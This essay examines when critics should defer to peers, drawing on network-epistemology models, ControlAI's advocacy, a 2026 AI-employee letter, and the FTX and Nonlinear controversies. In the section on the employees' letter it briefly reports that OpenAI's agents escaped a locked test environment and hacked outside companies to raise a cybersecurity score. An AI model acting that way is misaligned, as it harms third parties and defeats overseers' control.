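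This bad luck has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had known only her own result, she would still have put the probability at about 0.56 and run another trial.

Zollman then simulated groups of up to about ten researchers. In some groups the researchers formed a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results, while in others everyone saw everyone's results. He also tried a wheel, which is a ring with one member connected to everybody. Across 10,000 runs of each arrangement, the rings settled on the better treatment most often. The fully connected groups did so least often but were much faster. In a ring, a run of bad luck discourages only a few people, and the rest carry on experimenting.

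The ring's advantage, which seems to support keeping research groups apart, shrinks as the gap between the two options widens. Zollman had made the options almost identical, with success rates of 50% and 50.1%. Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor (2017) repeated the simulations with different numbers in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*. In groups of ten who each ran 1,000 trials a round, raising the better rate to 51% cut the ring's advantage to less than two percentage points, and raising it to 52.5% eliminated the advantage.

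Large groups also gained little from sharing less. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the ring found the right answer in every run and the fully connected group in 99.12% of them. The ring took 1,977 rounds on average, against 20 for the fully connected group. Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that sharing less helps only when there are few researchers, they collect little data at a time, and the options are nearly equal. In other conditions it only slows everyone down.

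They also found it odd to recommend ignoring data exactly when good data are scarce. A group can instead have a few stubborn members who keep testing an unpopular option, or it can demand more evidence before giving an option up, and everybody still sees all the results. They mention other simulations by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which some members only try to persuade the rest of their own view. Well-connected groups did better in those too, presumably because people who share information are harder to mislead.

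Zollman has largely accepted the correction. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) reports that varied opinions and approaches help groups with hard problems but do little for easy ones, and that preserving this variety delays agreement and can divide a community into camps. In several laboratory experiments, as in the models, limiting information sometimes improved a group's search.

AI safety strategy looks like a hard problem, since there are few organisations, feedback is slow, and people can't easily tell which plan is better. The models are too simple to establish this, and Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody knows which real communities they fit. Still, the models expose a gap in the advice to comply in action and defy in thought. A group whose members often disagree in private can learn nothing from that disagreement if none of them ever acts on a minority view.

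### What to tell lawmakers

AI safety organisations faced this problem when they talked to politicians. They could say that AI might kill everyone, or they could start with something more familiar and hope to raise that risk later. If one group's warning sounded absurd, politicians might stop listening to all of them, so each group had a reason to hold back that warning until most of the others thought the time was right.

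Gabriel Alfour devised the main campaign of ControlAI, an advocacy group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (February 2026), he accused much of the field of avoiding the subject of extinction. He wrote that many experts had warned ControlAI that it could not talk to politicians about extinction because the subject was too far outside the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people consider respectable. Some recommended working on "current issues" instead.

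Alfour's "spectre" is a habit, not a secret agreement. He attributes it to fear, a taste for over-clever plans, and the self-interest of people with ties to AI companies. He wrote that the community offers people with all kinds of talents respectable jobs that don't involve telling the public about extinction. Engineers can join a company's safety team or test its models, policy specialists can join a discreet think tank, and donors can fund any of this work.

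A group can fall into such a habit even if every member reasons well. Zollman's survey describes an experiment in which people each draw three marbles from a bag and then announce in turn whether they think it contains more red or more blue. The fourth person draws two blue and one red after hearing three people say "red". The first speaker must have drawn at least two reds, and the next two answers are probably further evidence for red, so the fourth person says "red" as well. Everyone after her does the same, and the group never learns what she and the later speakers drew. If AI policy groups stayed off the subject of extinction partly because other groups did, ten organisations might have kept silent because of the experience of one or two.

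ControlAI tried the unpopular option and, Alfour reported, briefed over 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, 112 of whom supported its campaign. He also reported that the House of Lords held two debates in January 2026 on extinction risk and a possible moratorium on superintelligence. In his experience, most politicians had never heard the argument, and persuading them was the easiest part.

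Later figures are similar. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, reports that 125 parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement by 5 May 2026. The campaign had begun sixteen months earlier with no parliamentary contacts and about three staff to brief politicians. Nearly half of those who came to a meeting as non-supporters later signed. The campaign gained supporters about twice as fast as Zero Hour, a climate campaign that won the support of 246 parliamentarians in five and a half years. Both writers disclosed that they belong to a group that some of ControlAI's staff founded and that ControlAI commented on their draft, and they invited criticism.

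The statement is milder than Alfour's essay. It reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It says directly that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and it calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. A politician can sign it without personally predicting that AI will kill everyone.

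A critic commenting on *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community* counted only 35 of the House of Commons' 650 members among the 112 supporters. The rest sat in the Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish assemblies. The critic looked up five of the MPs and found that one had spoken about superintelligence. His speech relied heavily on experiments by Apollo, an organisation that tests AI models. Alfour had called this kind of work a distraction. Another commenter thought that politicians will sign a vague statement once they know about a problem, but will need much more persuading to pass a law that costs companies a lot of money.

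The campaign has moved a little beyond signatures. In March 2026 eleven MPs backed an amendment that would let the government order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, but the Commons had not considered it by the May assessment. *Best practices already exist*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that in Canada one ControlAI employee got MPs from several parties on record and brought about parliamentary hearings. It also argues that waiting for a frightening incident won't work, because officials who know nothing about AI won't understand the incident when it comes.

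Public warnings about AI can backfire, which is a better argument for caution than the fear of embarrassment. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that a community of technical specialists raised the alarm about extinction before it had built a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into politics. It suggests that a violent attack, which AI safety insiders condemned, may have been a foreseeable result. Loud warnings also give opponents something to criticise. From the New World's *The Past and Future of AI Safety* complains that "one-sided narratives" from a group funded by Open Philanthropy swayed lawmakers while mainstream experts got on with their work.

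But milder messages carry risks too. Before its present campaign, ControlAI campaigned against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and recordings. Oliver Habryka called that campaign misleading and guessed that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it was misleading and said its published report set out the arguments. Whoever is right, a group invites suspicion about its motives when it campaigns on an issue other than the one it is worried about.

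ControlAI's results are strong evidence against the prediction that lawmakers would refuse to listen. They don't show that testing models or working on smaller reforms does less good, and Alfour's critics are right to object when he treats such work as evasion. Lawmakers who have heard the warning still need to know what the models can do, which requires testing.

An agreement among AI safety groups to avoid the subject would therefore have been a mistake. If ControlAI had followed an imagined vote of its peers, it would have kept quiet, at least on Alfour's account of what they said, and nobody would have found out that they were wrong. The trial was also fairly safe, because a politician who thought one briefing absurd could forget it, and ControlAI could have stopped after twenty bad meetings. A sudden, nationwide campaign of alarm would have been harder to call off. By April 2026, though,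 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) was reporting that groups worried about AI had begun recruiting online content creators to spread the extinction warning, so parts of the field were no longer holding back.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and later said the industry "may have to pace" AI development so that society could adapt.

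A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a one-sentence open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers wanted governments and companies to be able to slow AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow it yet. The headline of CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) is therefore misleading. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, more accurately describes the request as one for the means to slow down if that ever becomes necessary.

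SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signers on the first day, all from companies that build the most advanced models. By early August Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324. Senior figures signed alongside junior staff. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reports that they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs his own company.

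OpenAI also backed the idea as a company. In a statement reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said that the world may "at some point in the future" need to pace AI, and that it hoped to contribute to US government-led work on the tools.

The companies' support made the request more credible in Washington, because officials could hardly dismiss it as the complaint of a few unhappy employees. It also addressed a real obstacle to slowing down. One company can spoil the effort by carrying on, because a rival that pauses alone may lose ground to it. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best for itself by refusing to cooperate and all end up worse off. Discussion alone won't remove the obstacle, because it comes from self-interest as well as honest error. Companies need some way to verify that the others have slowed down too, and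 thezvi argued that people must start work on this early or it will come too late.

However, the letter became a weaker check on the companies when their leaders signed it. Outsiders take notice when employees criticise their employer, because the employees are risking something. Once the chief executive has signed, employees need little courage to add their names, and the number of signatures no longer shows how many people disagree with management. The wording also suited management, because it gave the main task to the government, set no date or danger level at which anyone would have to slow down, and committed no company to anything. A sharper letter might have had only a hundred signatures, but the public would have learned more from them about opinion inside the companies.

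The broad wording of the July statement did not stop Amodei, who signed it, from publishing a more detailed proposal in September. On balance, the endorsement probably helped the cause of international coordination, and the employers' agreement did not make their staff's support less sincere. But the companies still needed critics who would ask them for something they did not want to give.

### When criticism cannot be undone

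People who want to criticise a leader or an organisation in public may be told to defer to colleagues who would rather they didn't. The unilateralist's curse supports this advice most strongly when one person can do something that affects everyone and can't be reversed. In the late 1970s, staff at the Progressive, an American magazine, worked out how a hydrogen bomb works and published the result, although the four governments thought to know the secret had each chosen to keep it. Once the information was published, it couldn't be made secret again. Publishing a dangerous laboratory method and revealing the name of a confidential source are acts of the same kind.

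Most criticism is different because it gives readers reasons they can examine, as when an essay argues that a company's safety plan is weak or that a famous researcher's forecasts were bad. If the critic is wrong, others can say so, and the mistake may lead someone to explain the plan better. Asking critics to wait for a majority to agree makes no more sense than asking one of Zollman's researchers to hide a result until the others agree with it.

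Accusing a named person of misconduct is a harder case because it provides information and also does damage. Corrections rarely reach as many people as the original claim. Zollman's survey cites a model by LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor in which this happens because only people who have already heard a false claim take up and pass on the correction. A critic can reduce this risk by showing a draft to the accused and to someone likely to disagree with it. This applies the discussion remedy on a small scale without giving anybody a veto.

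Bostrom and colleagues assume that people who know the same facts but stay silent have judged the act harmful. In a small professional community, such people may instead be afraid of losing a friend, a job or a grant, so their silence is weaker evidence than the model implies. Bostrom and colleagues accept that a norm of conformity makes things worse where people are already too reluctant to speak. Building a more powerful AI is nearly the opposite case, because investors reward optimists and one company is enough to start a race. It is therefore consistent to want more deference among AI companies and less among their critics.

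A rule that critics must first get everyone's approval would be especially harmful. The public would miss most justified warnings even if a critic needed approval from five honest colleagues who had nothing to lose and made mistakes no more often than the judges in the model.

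## Sam Bankman-Fried and the warnings before FTX collapsed

In 2018 several of Sam Bankman-Fried's colleagues decided that he was dishonest and, according to later reporting, privately warned leaders of the effective altruism movement. They made no public accusation, so most of the movement heard only rumours, if anything. By the time FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed four years later, two of the leaders his colleagues had reportedly warned were helping to give away his money. The collapse left customers, investors and lenders more than $11 billion short.

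### A donor from inside the movement

Bankman-Fried was a student at MIT when he met the philosopher Will MacAskill in 2013. MacAskill persuaded him to take a well-paid job in finance and give the money away, which effective altruists call "earning to give". TIME reported this in its March 2023 investigation, *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*. By about 2017, Bankman-Fried was one of the four largest donors to 80,000 Hours, an EA careers charity. *We need an independent investigation*, an anonymous 2024 post that gathers the public record, adds that he was among the largest donors to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), sat on its board and worked there for about two months.

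In autumn 2017 Bankman-Fried and Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of CEA, founded Alameda Research, which traded cryptocurrency. They planned to give half the profits to EA causes, and almost all the early staff were effective altruists. Two EA donors supplied the first money. Luke Ding invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent cryptocurrency worth $110 million. TIME's sources said that without such donors Alameda would have needed months to raise nearly as much, and on worse terms. Bankman-Fried started FTX in spring 2019 while still running Alameda.

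FTX's money soon reached AI companies and AI safety groups. In 2021 FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic, for a stake the American Bankruptcy Institute later put at about 7.8%. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the shares for about $1.3 billion, according to crypto.news' *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m*.

In February 2022 the FTX Foundation, which Bankman-Fried largely paid for, opened the Future Fund to support projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects. Nick Beckstead, another philosopher, ran it, and MacAskill was on its small team. The fund planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year. According to the newsletter *EA Updates for April 2022* (2022), giving $100 million in the first year, and potentially much more over time, would put the fund on a similar level to Open Philanthropy, then the movement's largest funder. To spend so much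 quickly, the fund invited 21 part-time grantmakers to choose projects. It offered them budgets that typically ran from $250,000 to a few million dollars, to spend in about six months, according to FTX Future Fund's *The Future Fund’s Regranting Program*.

TIME counted more than $160 million in grants made to EA causes in under nine months. About $33 million went to organisations connected to MacAskill: $17.9 million to Longview Philanthropy, $13.9 million to CEA and $1.2 million to the Global Priorities Institute.

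### What his colleagues reported

Alameda was in trouble within months. Naia Bouscal, a software engineer there, told TIME that the staff did not know how much money the firm had, because it kept no clear record of its trades. She said that Bankman-Fried treated the firm's own money and its trading capital as "all one pool". In early April 2018 four executives confronted him at the firm's office in Berkeley. In their planning document, they accused him of gross negligence, "misreporting numbers" and failing to tell investors about poor results, and wrote that he would lie for his own gain. They offered to buy him out if he resigned as chief executive. He refused, and the rest of the management team left, along with about half of the 30 employees.

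In the weeks before and months after this confrontation, Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, according to four people who knew of the conversations. Mac Aulay reportedly told them that Bankman-Fried was dishonest, that he had taken sole ownership of Alameda after promising to share it, and that he had inappropriate relationships with subordinates. Bouscal recalled that MacAskill "basically took Sam's side". She is a close friend of Mac Aulay and was waiting in an airport while Mac Aulay spoke to him by phone, so her account is second-hand and may be partisan. But TIME saw emails in which a senior figure in the movement described raising doubts about Bankman-Fried's trustworthiness with MacAskill, who dismissed them as "rumor".

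MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions while an investigation was under way, and Karnofsky did not respond. MacAskill later gave a milder account, which the anonymous post compares with TIME's. He said that he heard about the dispute only afterwards, and he described complaints about bad management and excessive risk-taking. He also said that he had heard in 2022 of only one relationship with a colleague at early Alameda, and that nobody had told him it was a bad one. Both sides may be sincere, since people remember old conversations poorly, but emails from the time could settle much of the disagreement.

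The leaders had some reason to hesitate. Some of them distrusted Mac Aulay because of internal politics during her time at CEA, and founders of young companies often fall out. But even without knowing whose account was true, they could have noticed how many people had left. A quarrel between two founders does not easily explain why the whole management team and half the staff left.

Other witnesses kept quiet. One early Alameda employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement and friendship with MacAskill discouraged people who hoped to work at an EA organisation from criticising him. Someone who did speak up recalled Bankman-Fried implying that he could destroy him, because MacAskill and Karnofsky would believe Bankman-Fried.

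Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* reported that CEA's trustees considered allegations of unethical business practices against Bankman-Fried and took no action. TIME described an internal investigation in 2019 that MacAskill helped conduct, which may have been the same inquiry. Bankman-Fried left CEA's board that year. MacAskill later said this was because the board had decided to start reforming itself and Bankman-Fried had agreed to step down.

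In July 2022, according to a New Yorker article quoted in the anonymous post, someone also warned a private Slack group of EA leaders that a government body was investigating Bankman-Fried for a crime, and that his reputation might get "much, much worse". A member of the group recalled little response beyond thanks. MacAskill said he did not recall seeing the message. Earlier that year, he had offered to introduce Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter. Musk asked whether he would vouch for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!"

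### What the courts later proved

In 2023 a Manhattan jury convicted Bankman-Fried of two counts of fraud and five of conspiracy, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Associated Press' *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (2026) puts the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. Bankman-Fried had testified that he made mistakes but never stole. On appeal, his lawyers argued that the judge had wrongly excluded evidence that he believed FTX could cover its customers' withdrawals. In June 2026 the appeals court unanimously rejected that argument, holding that he defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, even if he expected to return it. The Spokesman-Review's *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction* reports that he is seeking a presidential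 pardon.

The court's findings overlap with only part of what his colleagues alleged in 2018:

| Allegation about Alameda, 2018 | What the FTX case established |
|---|---|
| He mixed different kinds of money and kept poor accounts | He spent FTX customers' money on property, political donations and investments |
| He misreported numbers and kept bad results from investors | He defrauded investors and falsified business records to hide transactions |
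| He broke a promise to share ownership of Alameda | Nothing: this was outside the charges |
| He had inappropriate relationships with subordinates | Nothing: this was outside the charges |

Prosecutors dated the fraud from 2019, after the colleagues who complained about Bankman-Fried had left Alameda. None of those colleagues claims to have warned of a specific crime or to have foreseen the scale of what followed. Ben West, who also left Alameda before FTX existed, writes in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* that people in his position could not have had first-hand knowledge of improper dealings between the two companies. TIME reported no allegation of criminal behaviour by the movement's leaders. It remains an open question what those leaders should have done about Bankman-Fried, whom several former colleagues had called a liar.

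### The checks at Effective Ventures

Effective Ventures was the charity with the most reason to ask about Bankman-Fried. It began in 2011 as an umbrella for two small projects and grew into two legally separate charities, one British and one American. By November 2022 they housed about a dozen projects, including CEA, 80,000 Hours and the Centre for the Governance of AI, with combined budgets of more than $100 million. Neither charity had a chief executive, so volunteer boards made the decisions. Zach Robinson, who took over the American charity after the collapse, describes in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (Robinson, 2024) how far their controls had fallen behind their growth. He writes that there was one in-house lawyer, who had started in July 2022. Some projects had already spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid.

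Two trustees of the British charity also worked for its donor. Beckstead was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, found in *Charity Inquiry* (2024) that these roles made it unclear at any given time whether the two were acting for the charity or for the foundation. The charity had rules on conflicts of interest but gave trustees no formal training in them, and it did not require new trustees to disclose potential conflicts until October 2022. The Commission found no evidence that any conflict over FTX money had gone unmanaged or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. Still, a board that included the head of the donor's foundation was poorly placed to scrutinise the donor.

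The controls worked better after FTX failed. The other trustees excluded Beckstead and MacAskill from all discussions of the bankruptcy. The British charity set aside the FTX money it still held, reported the matter to the regulator within eight days of the bankruptcy, and later repaid about $4.2 million. Effective Ventures' December 2023 statement, *EV updates*, puts the two charities' combined repayment at $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Some of the original donors let the charities use their gifts for the repayment so that later donors would not bear the cost.

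Effective Ventures also hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. Legal fees for this and related work exceeded $750,000. The charity published one finding, that Mintz saw no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the criminal fraud. Halperin (2023), a lawyer at the firm, confirmed this and noted that three of Bankman-Fried's deputies had testified that only they and he knew.

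Robinson writes that the charity's leaders also wanted to learn whether anyone had done something that should affect their fitness for influential positions, but they published no answer. According to Robinson, more detail could expose people who had spoken in confidence and could waive legal privilege, which protects communications between lawyers and clients. These are real constraints, but the published conclusion clears the charity's people of knowing about a crime and does not assess their judgement.

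The Charity Commission was a much stronger check. It could demand documents, was independent of the charity and published its own report. It found weaknesses in the charity's governance, but concluded that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" after the collapse. Effective Ventures (2024) announced that the inquiry had "found no wrongdoing", a phrase not in the report. The inquiry covered only one charity's assets and governance, and the report does not mention the Alameda warnings.

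In late 2022 the charity's staff and board members, including those who knew most, needed central approval for every public statement about FTX. MacAskill tried several times to post something, but the charity's lawyers strongly advised against it. Robinson writes that the leaders followed legal advice largely because they had no firm view themselves, and that when they pressed the lawyers for reasons, they often found the advice too broad. He thinks the policy may have prevented undeserved lawsuits but seriously harmed the community's ability to understand what had happened. The charity relaxed most of the restrictions in February 2023, but MacAskill did not publish his reflections until April 2024.

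### Whether the movement should have known better

Bankman-Fried deceived professional investors too. Venture capital firms such as Sequoia Capital and Paradigm put around $2 billion into FTX and later wrote it off, according to Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024). These firms had their own money at stake and assessed companies for a living, so if they missed the fraud, a few philosophers were very unlikely to find it. A commenter under *Quick update on leaving the board of EV*, a post by former board member Rebecca Kagan, wrote that rumour mills are not very good at detecting fraud.

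This is a good defence against the charge that EA leaders should have detected the fraud, but it does much less to excuse their public support for him. An investor has to decide whether a company is likely to make money. MacAskill and his colleagues also had to decide whether to promote Bankman-Fried as a good person, and they had evidence about this that outside investors probably lacked. They knew people who had worked with him, and the complaints were about his honesty.

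A rough calculation with invented inputs shows how much such evidence might raise the probability of fraud. If 2% of founders as rich as Bankman-Fried were running a large fraud, and complaints like those from Alameda were five times as common about fraudsters as about honest founders, the complaints would raise the probability of fraud from 2% to about 9% (odds of 1:49 would become 5:49). If the probability were near 9%, it would be reckless to vouch for him without asking for audited accounts, even though it would be unjust to call him a criminal.

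Colleagues had called Bankman-Fried negligent, but their warnings became easier to forget after he built the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange, which seemed to refute them. As far as outsiders could tell, the exchange's success showed that he could run a profitable business, but it had no bearing on whether he lied.

The leaders also had a strong incentive to think well of Bankman-Fried. An anonymous person who had worked closely with MacAskill told TIME that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he hadn't been so rich. This is one person's view of other people's motives, and MacAskill said after the collapse that he felt rage at Bankman-Fried and hatred of himself for falling for the deception. MacAskill may have been sincere throughout, but even an honest person who benefits from a donor will find it easier to believe the donor's side of a story, which is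 why organisations have rules on conflicts of interest.

Turning down the money might not have saved FTX's customers. But the movement also gave Bankman-Fried a good reputation, which he used to promote FTX. One advertisement showed his photograph beside a claim that he was in crypto to do the most good for the world.

Nobody had the job of checking Bankman-Fried. A commenter on the anonymous post, who had talked to some of the people involved, thought that no EA group outside FTX would have taken responsibility for even a $60,000 investigation. The commenter believed that Open Philanthropy did not see this as its job, and that CEA could not do it properly while taking FTX's money. Investigating such a powerful donor would have required people who did not depend on his support.

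### What changed, and what did not

Robinson's account of October 2024 describes the changes at Effective Ventures in detail. The main ones were these:

| Area | Before the collapse | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Volunteer boards made executive decisions | Each charity had a chief executive |
| Boards | Recruitment favoured philosophers and people familiar with EA | All members changed; operational experience and integrity counted for more |
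| Conflicts of interest | Board members seldom discussed the policy | Written declarations, annual reminders and a question at every vote |
| Donors | A policy existed, but how much checking it led to is unclear | Background checks on anyone likely to give more than $50,000 |
| Whistleblowing | Some staff may not have known the policy existed | Several contacts, and anonymous forms that reached the boards |
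| Spending | Projects could spend money that had not arrived | Minimum reserves and clearer limits on spending |

Not all of this was a response to FTX. The boards had begun discussing reform before it collapsed, and the charity revised its misconduct rules because of allegations against a board member.

Critics dispute how much the turnover shows. Kagan said she resigned over serious disagreements with the board and EA leaders, and complained that some leaders "had warning signs about SBF that they ignored" and then took no interest in reforms or investigations. The anonymous post objects that Robinson still presented the change of board members as institutional reform. Oliver Habryka said he had asked repeatedly and knew of nobody in the leadership who had lost a job over FTX. Robinson listed burnout, recusals, a misconduct claim and disagreement with the leadership among the reasons for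 the board departures, so the turnover is poor evidence that anyone was held accountable for a mistake.

The donor checks would probably have found nothing against Bankman-Fried in early 2022, because the screening service that Effective Ventures uses relies mainly on existing legal cases and reports of misbehaviour. Robinson doubts that the new process would have exposed the fraud, and thinks that doing so would have required an expert audit. The charity also now gives more weight to judgements of a donor's character, even without evidence of a crime, and this less formal change might have mattered more. At least one project has decided not to approach a donor because of the new process.

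Robinson also concluded that EA organisations undervalue professional experience compared with intelligence and shared values. Two readers who knew the charity's problems well were less sure. Each had reviewed the cases they knew of and found that outside experts had done better than effective altruists in some and worse in others. Experienced outsiders may therefore help most with specialised work such as accounting, where Robinson's argument is strongest.

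Kagan and others wanted an outside investigation with published findings, but Robinson decided against one. He argued that journalists and courts had already uncovered a great deal, and that people with private information would talk only if the investigator promised to keep it vague. He also thought sceptics would distrust an insider and an outsider would misunderstand the movement. These arguments count more against reconstructing the whole affair than against a short inquiry into a few specific disputes: who saw the Slack warning, what CEA's trustees concluded about Alameda, and what MacAskill heard in 2018. Emails and a few interviews might answer most of these questions, and an investigator could publish conclusions without naming every witness.

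The largest reform was to break up Effective Ventures. While a dozen projects shared one legal structure, a lawsuit over one project's donor threatened all of them, and lawyers could stop staff from speaking even when their project wanted to. In December 2023 the charity announced that every project would become independent. Several had left by October 2024, and Robinson expected the process to take up to two years from late 2023. Separate boards can each oversee one organisation more closely, but they need more trustees from a small pool of people who often know one another. Robinson was still running both CEA and the American charity because a long search had found no suitable replacement. He said he would step aside from decisions where their interests conflicted.

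Effective Ventures' former projects, now independent, may keep its policies or rewrite them. Robinson's account gives the chief executive's word on which rules Effective Ventures had adopted by late 2024, but it does not show which of them the former projects still followed in 2026.

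## The public investigation of Nonlinear

Nonlinear was much smaller than Effective Ventures and had almost nobody to examine its conduct, whereas Effective Ventures had trustees, a regulator and a law firm. Kat Woods and Emerson Spartz founded Nonlinear in 2021 and ran it with Spartz's brother Drew. They produced audio versions of forum posts about AI safety and effective altruism, ran essay prizes, made emergency grants to charities that lost money when FTX collapsed, and helped people start new projects. In September 2023 Ben Pace, a colleague of Oliver Habryka at Lightcone Infrastructure, publicly accused the founders of mistreating two former employees and frightening them into silence. The founders dispute most of his account, and the argument that followed was as much about Pace's methods as about Nonlinear.

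### A workplace with no outsiders

Woods and Emerson Spartz were a couple. They lived with Drew, and the three moved to a new rented house once or twice a month, often abroad. Most staff worked remotely, but an assistant and a project manager lived and travelled with the founders until mid-2022, when both employees left. Nonlinear covered their rent, groceries and travel, and eventually paid each of them $1,000 a month in cash.

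Pace's *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* (2023) reports that there was very little accounting and much confusion about what the founders would pay for. The two employees told him that they once spent several days driving around Puerto Rico looking for cheaper medical care, because they did not know whether Nonlinear would cover it. An employee with a grievance had to take it to people who controlled both her income and her housing, and who were tied to one another as romantic partners or brothers.

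Outsiders had little power over Nonlinear's founders, Woods and Spartz. One effective altruist with vague concerns tried to look up Nonlinear's trustees, learned that it was not a registered charity, and could not find anyone who oversaw the founders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, gave Nonlinear $599,000 in the first half of 2022, and Open Philanthropy gave $15,000. But Spartz paid for most of the work with money from his earlier internet businesses, so losing a grant would not have forced it to close.

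### Six months of interviews and one week of notice

In early 2023 Pace managed a shared office in Berkeley for people who worked on AI risk, and Woods and Drew Spartz applied to spend a week there. Woods's references praised her, but another contact said former employees felt exploited and were afraid to say so. Pace thought anyone could abuse a system that banned people over vague anonymous reports, so he let the two visit and told Woods his concerns. On the first day of the visit, someone else in the office brought him a similar report.

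Pace first planned to post one paragraph in the office's chat channel, saying that he had heard anonymous complaints, could not vouch for them, but took them seriously. His informant asked him not to, because the founders might retaliate against the two former employees. The employees later told him that they wanted an accusation too strong for people to dismiss, and he set out to make one.

He wrote in the post that this took 100 to 200 hours, and later revised the estimate to about 320. He spent more than 30 hours on calls with 10 to 15 people who had dealt with the founders, and read messages and bank records that the project manager gave him. He promised most of his interviewees strict confidentiality. He also said in the post that he would pay each of the two employees $5,000 of his own money for their time and courage.

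In *Effective Aspersions*, TracingWoodgrains (2023) reconstructed the days before Pace published. TracingWoodgrains is a law student who investigates quarrels in online communities and had never heard of Nonlinear before that December. Pace told the founders he planned to publish less than a week beforehand. About 60 hours before publication, he spoke with them on a call for three hours. They said his list of concerns contained fabrications and asked for a week to assemble evidence, but he refused. They saw a draft, which contained further accusations, 21 hours before publication. Spencer Greenberg, a long-standing member of the community, also read the draft on the last day and persuaded Pace to correct some errors. Two hours before publication, Greenberg sent messages that cast doubt on another claim, but Lightcone decided it was too late to change the text. By then the founders had threatened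 to sue for libel.

Pace and Habryka kept to the date partly because they had agreed it with five to ten sources and witnesses, many of whom wanted to know exactly when to expect trouble. Habryka saw the legal threat as intimidation and therefore as a reason to publish everything at once. He also thought another 40 hours of work was too much to ask. Pace feared that the founders would use any delay to discredit the two employees. When he first raised the complaints with Woods, she had repeatedly told him not to trust the project manager. She had also described a policy under which she and her staff would not say bad things about one another.

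### The allegations and Nonlinear's reply

Pace gave probabilities for his main conclusions in *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*. He was 90% confident that both employees had taken risks they strongly regretted, ended up worse off and needed several months to recover. He was 85% confident that they had credible reason to fear retaliation, far more than staff at any comparable organisation.

He warned readers that he had mostly looked for negative information. He suggested that they imagine the worst such a search would find about anybody, and change their minds only to the extent that his findings were worse. This is sound in theory, but readers had little to compare the findings with, because hardly any other small organisation had gone through 300 hours of hostile research.

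Woods replied on 12 December 2023 with *Nonlinear's Evidence*, a document of more than 70,000 words that included screenshots, payment records and a contract. These are some of the main points in dispute:

| Allegation | Nonlinear's reply |
|---|---|
| Pay was tiny and left the employees dependent on the founders | Cash was a small part of a package worth about $70,000 a year, which the assistant had accepted in writing |
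| The founders cut the employees off from family and friends | The assistant's boyfriend was with them 40% of the time, and the project manager spent one of her four months with her family |
| Nobody would fetch vegan food for the project manager when she was ill, so she barely ate for two days | The house had vegan food, and the founders went out and bought more |
| The founders asked her to carry illegal drugs across a border | They thought the drugs needed no prescription there and dropped the request when they learned otherwise |
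| Woods sent messages that threatened the project manager's career | The messages mean something very different in context |

The contract undermines Pace's statement that Nonlinear had verbally agreed to a salary of about $75,000. But *Nonlinear's Evidence* values the travel and living costs at about $58,000 of the $70,000, and an employee cannot save those benefits or use them to rent her own flat. Even TracingWoodgrains, who defends Nonlinear on most points, rejects the idea that such benefits are equivalent to pay.

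Pace told the food story carelessly, stating it as fact and then printing the founders' denial underneath. TracingWoodgrains leaves out that denial when quoting the passage. Screenshots that arrived after publication seem to show that the project manager did get food that day, as a member of the Lightcone team acknowledged. TracingWoodgrains objects that Pace's wording about the drugs suggests cartels, when the founders meant ADHD medicine from a pharmacy. However, Pace's summary of the founders' account also mentions recreational drugs, and Habryka believed there was more to the story.

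Woods's reply is much weaker on the charge of retaliation. Several people besides the two employees told Pace that Spartz's stories about defeating business opponents had frightened them. Spartz agreed that he told effective altruists his most cut-throat stories, and said he did so to toughen them up. He denied a report that he would hire someone to stalk an opponent, and thought he must have been describing what others might do. An employee who had heard such stories could reasonably have been afraid of him, even if he never intended to harm her.

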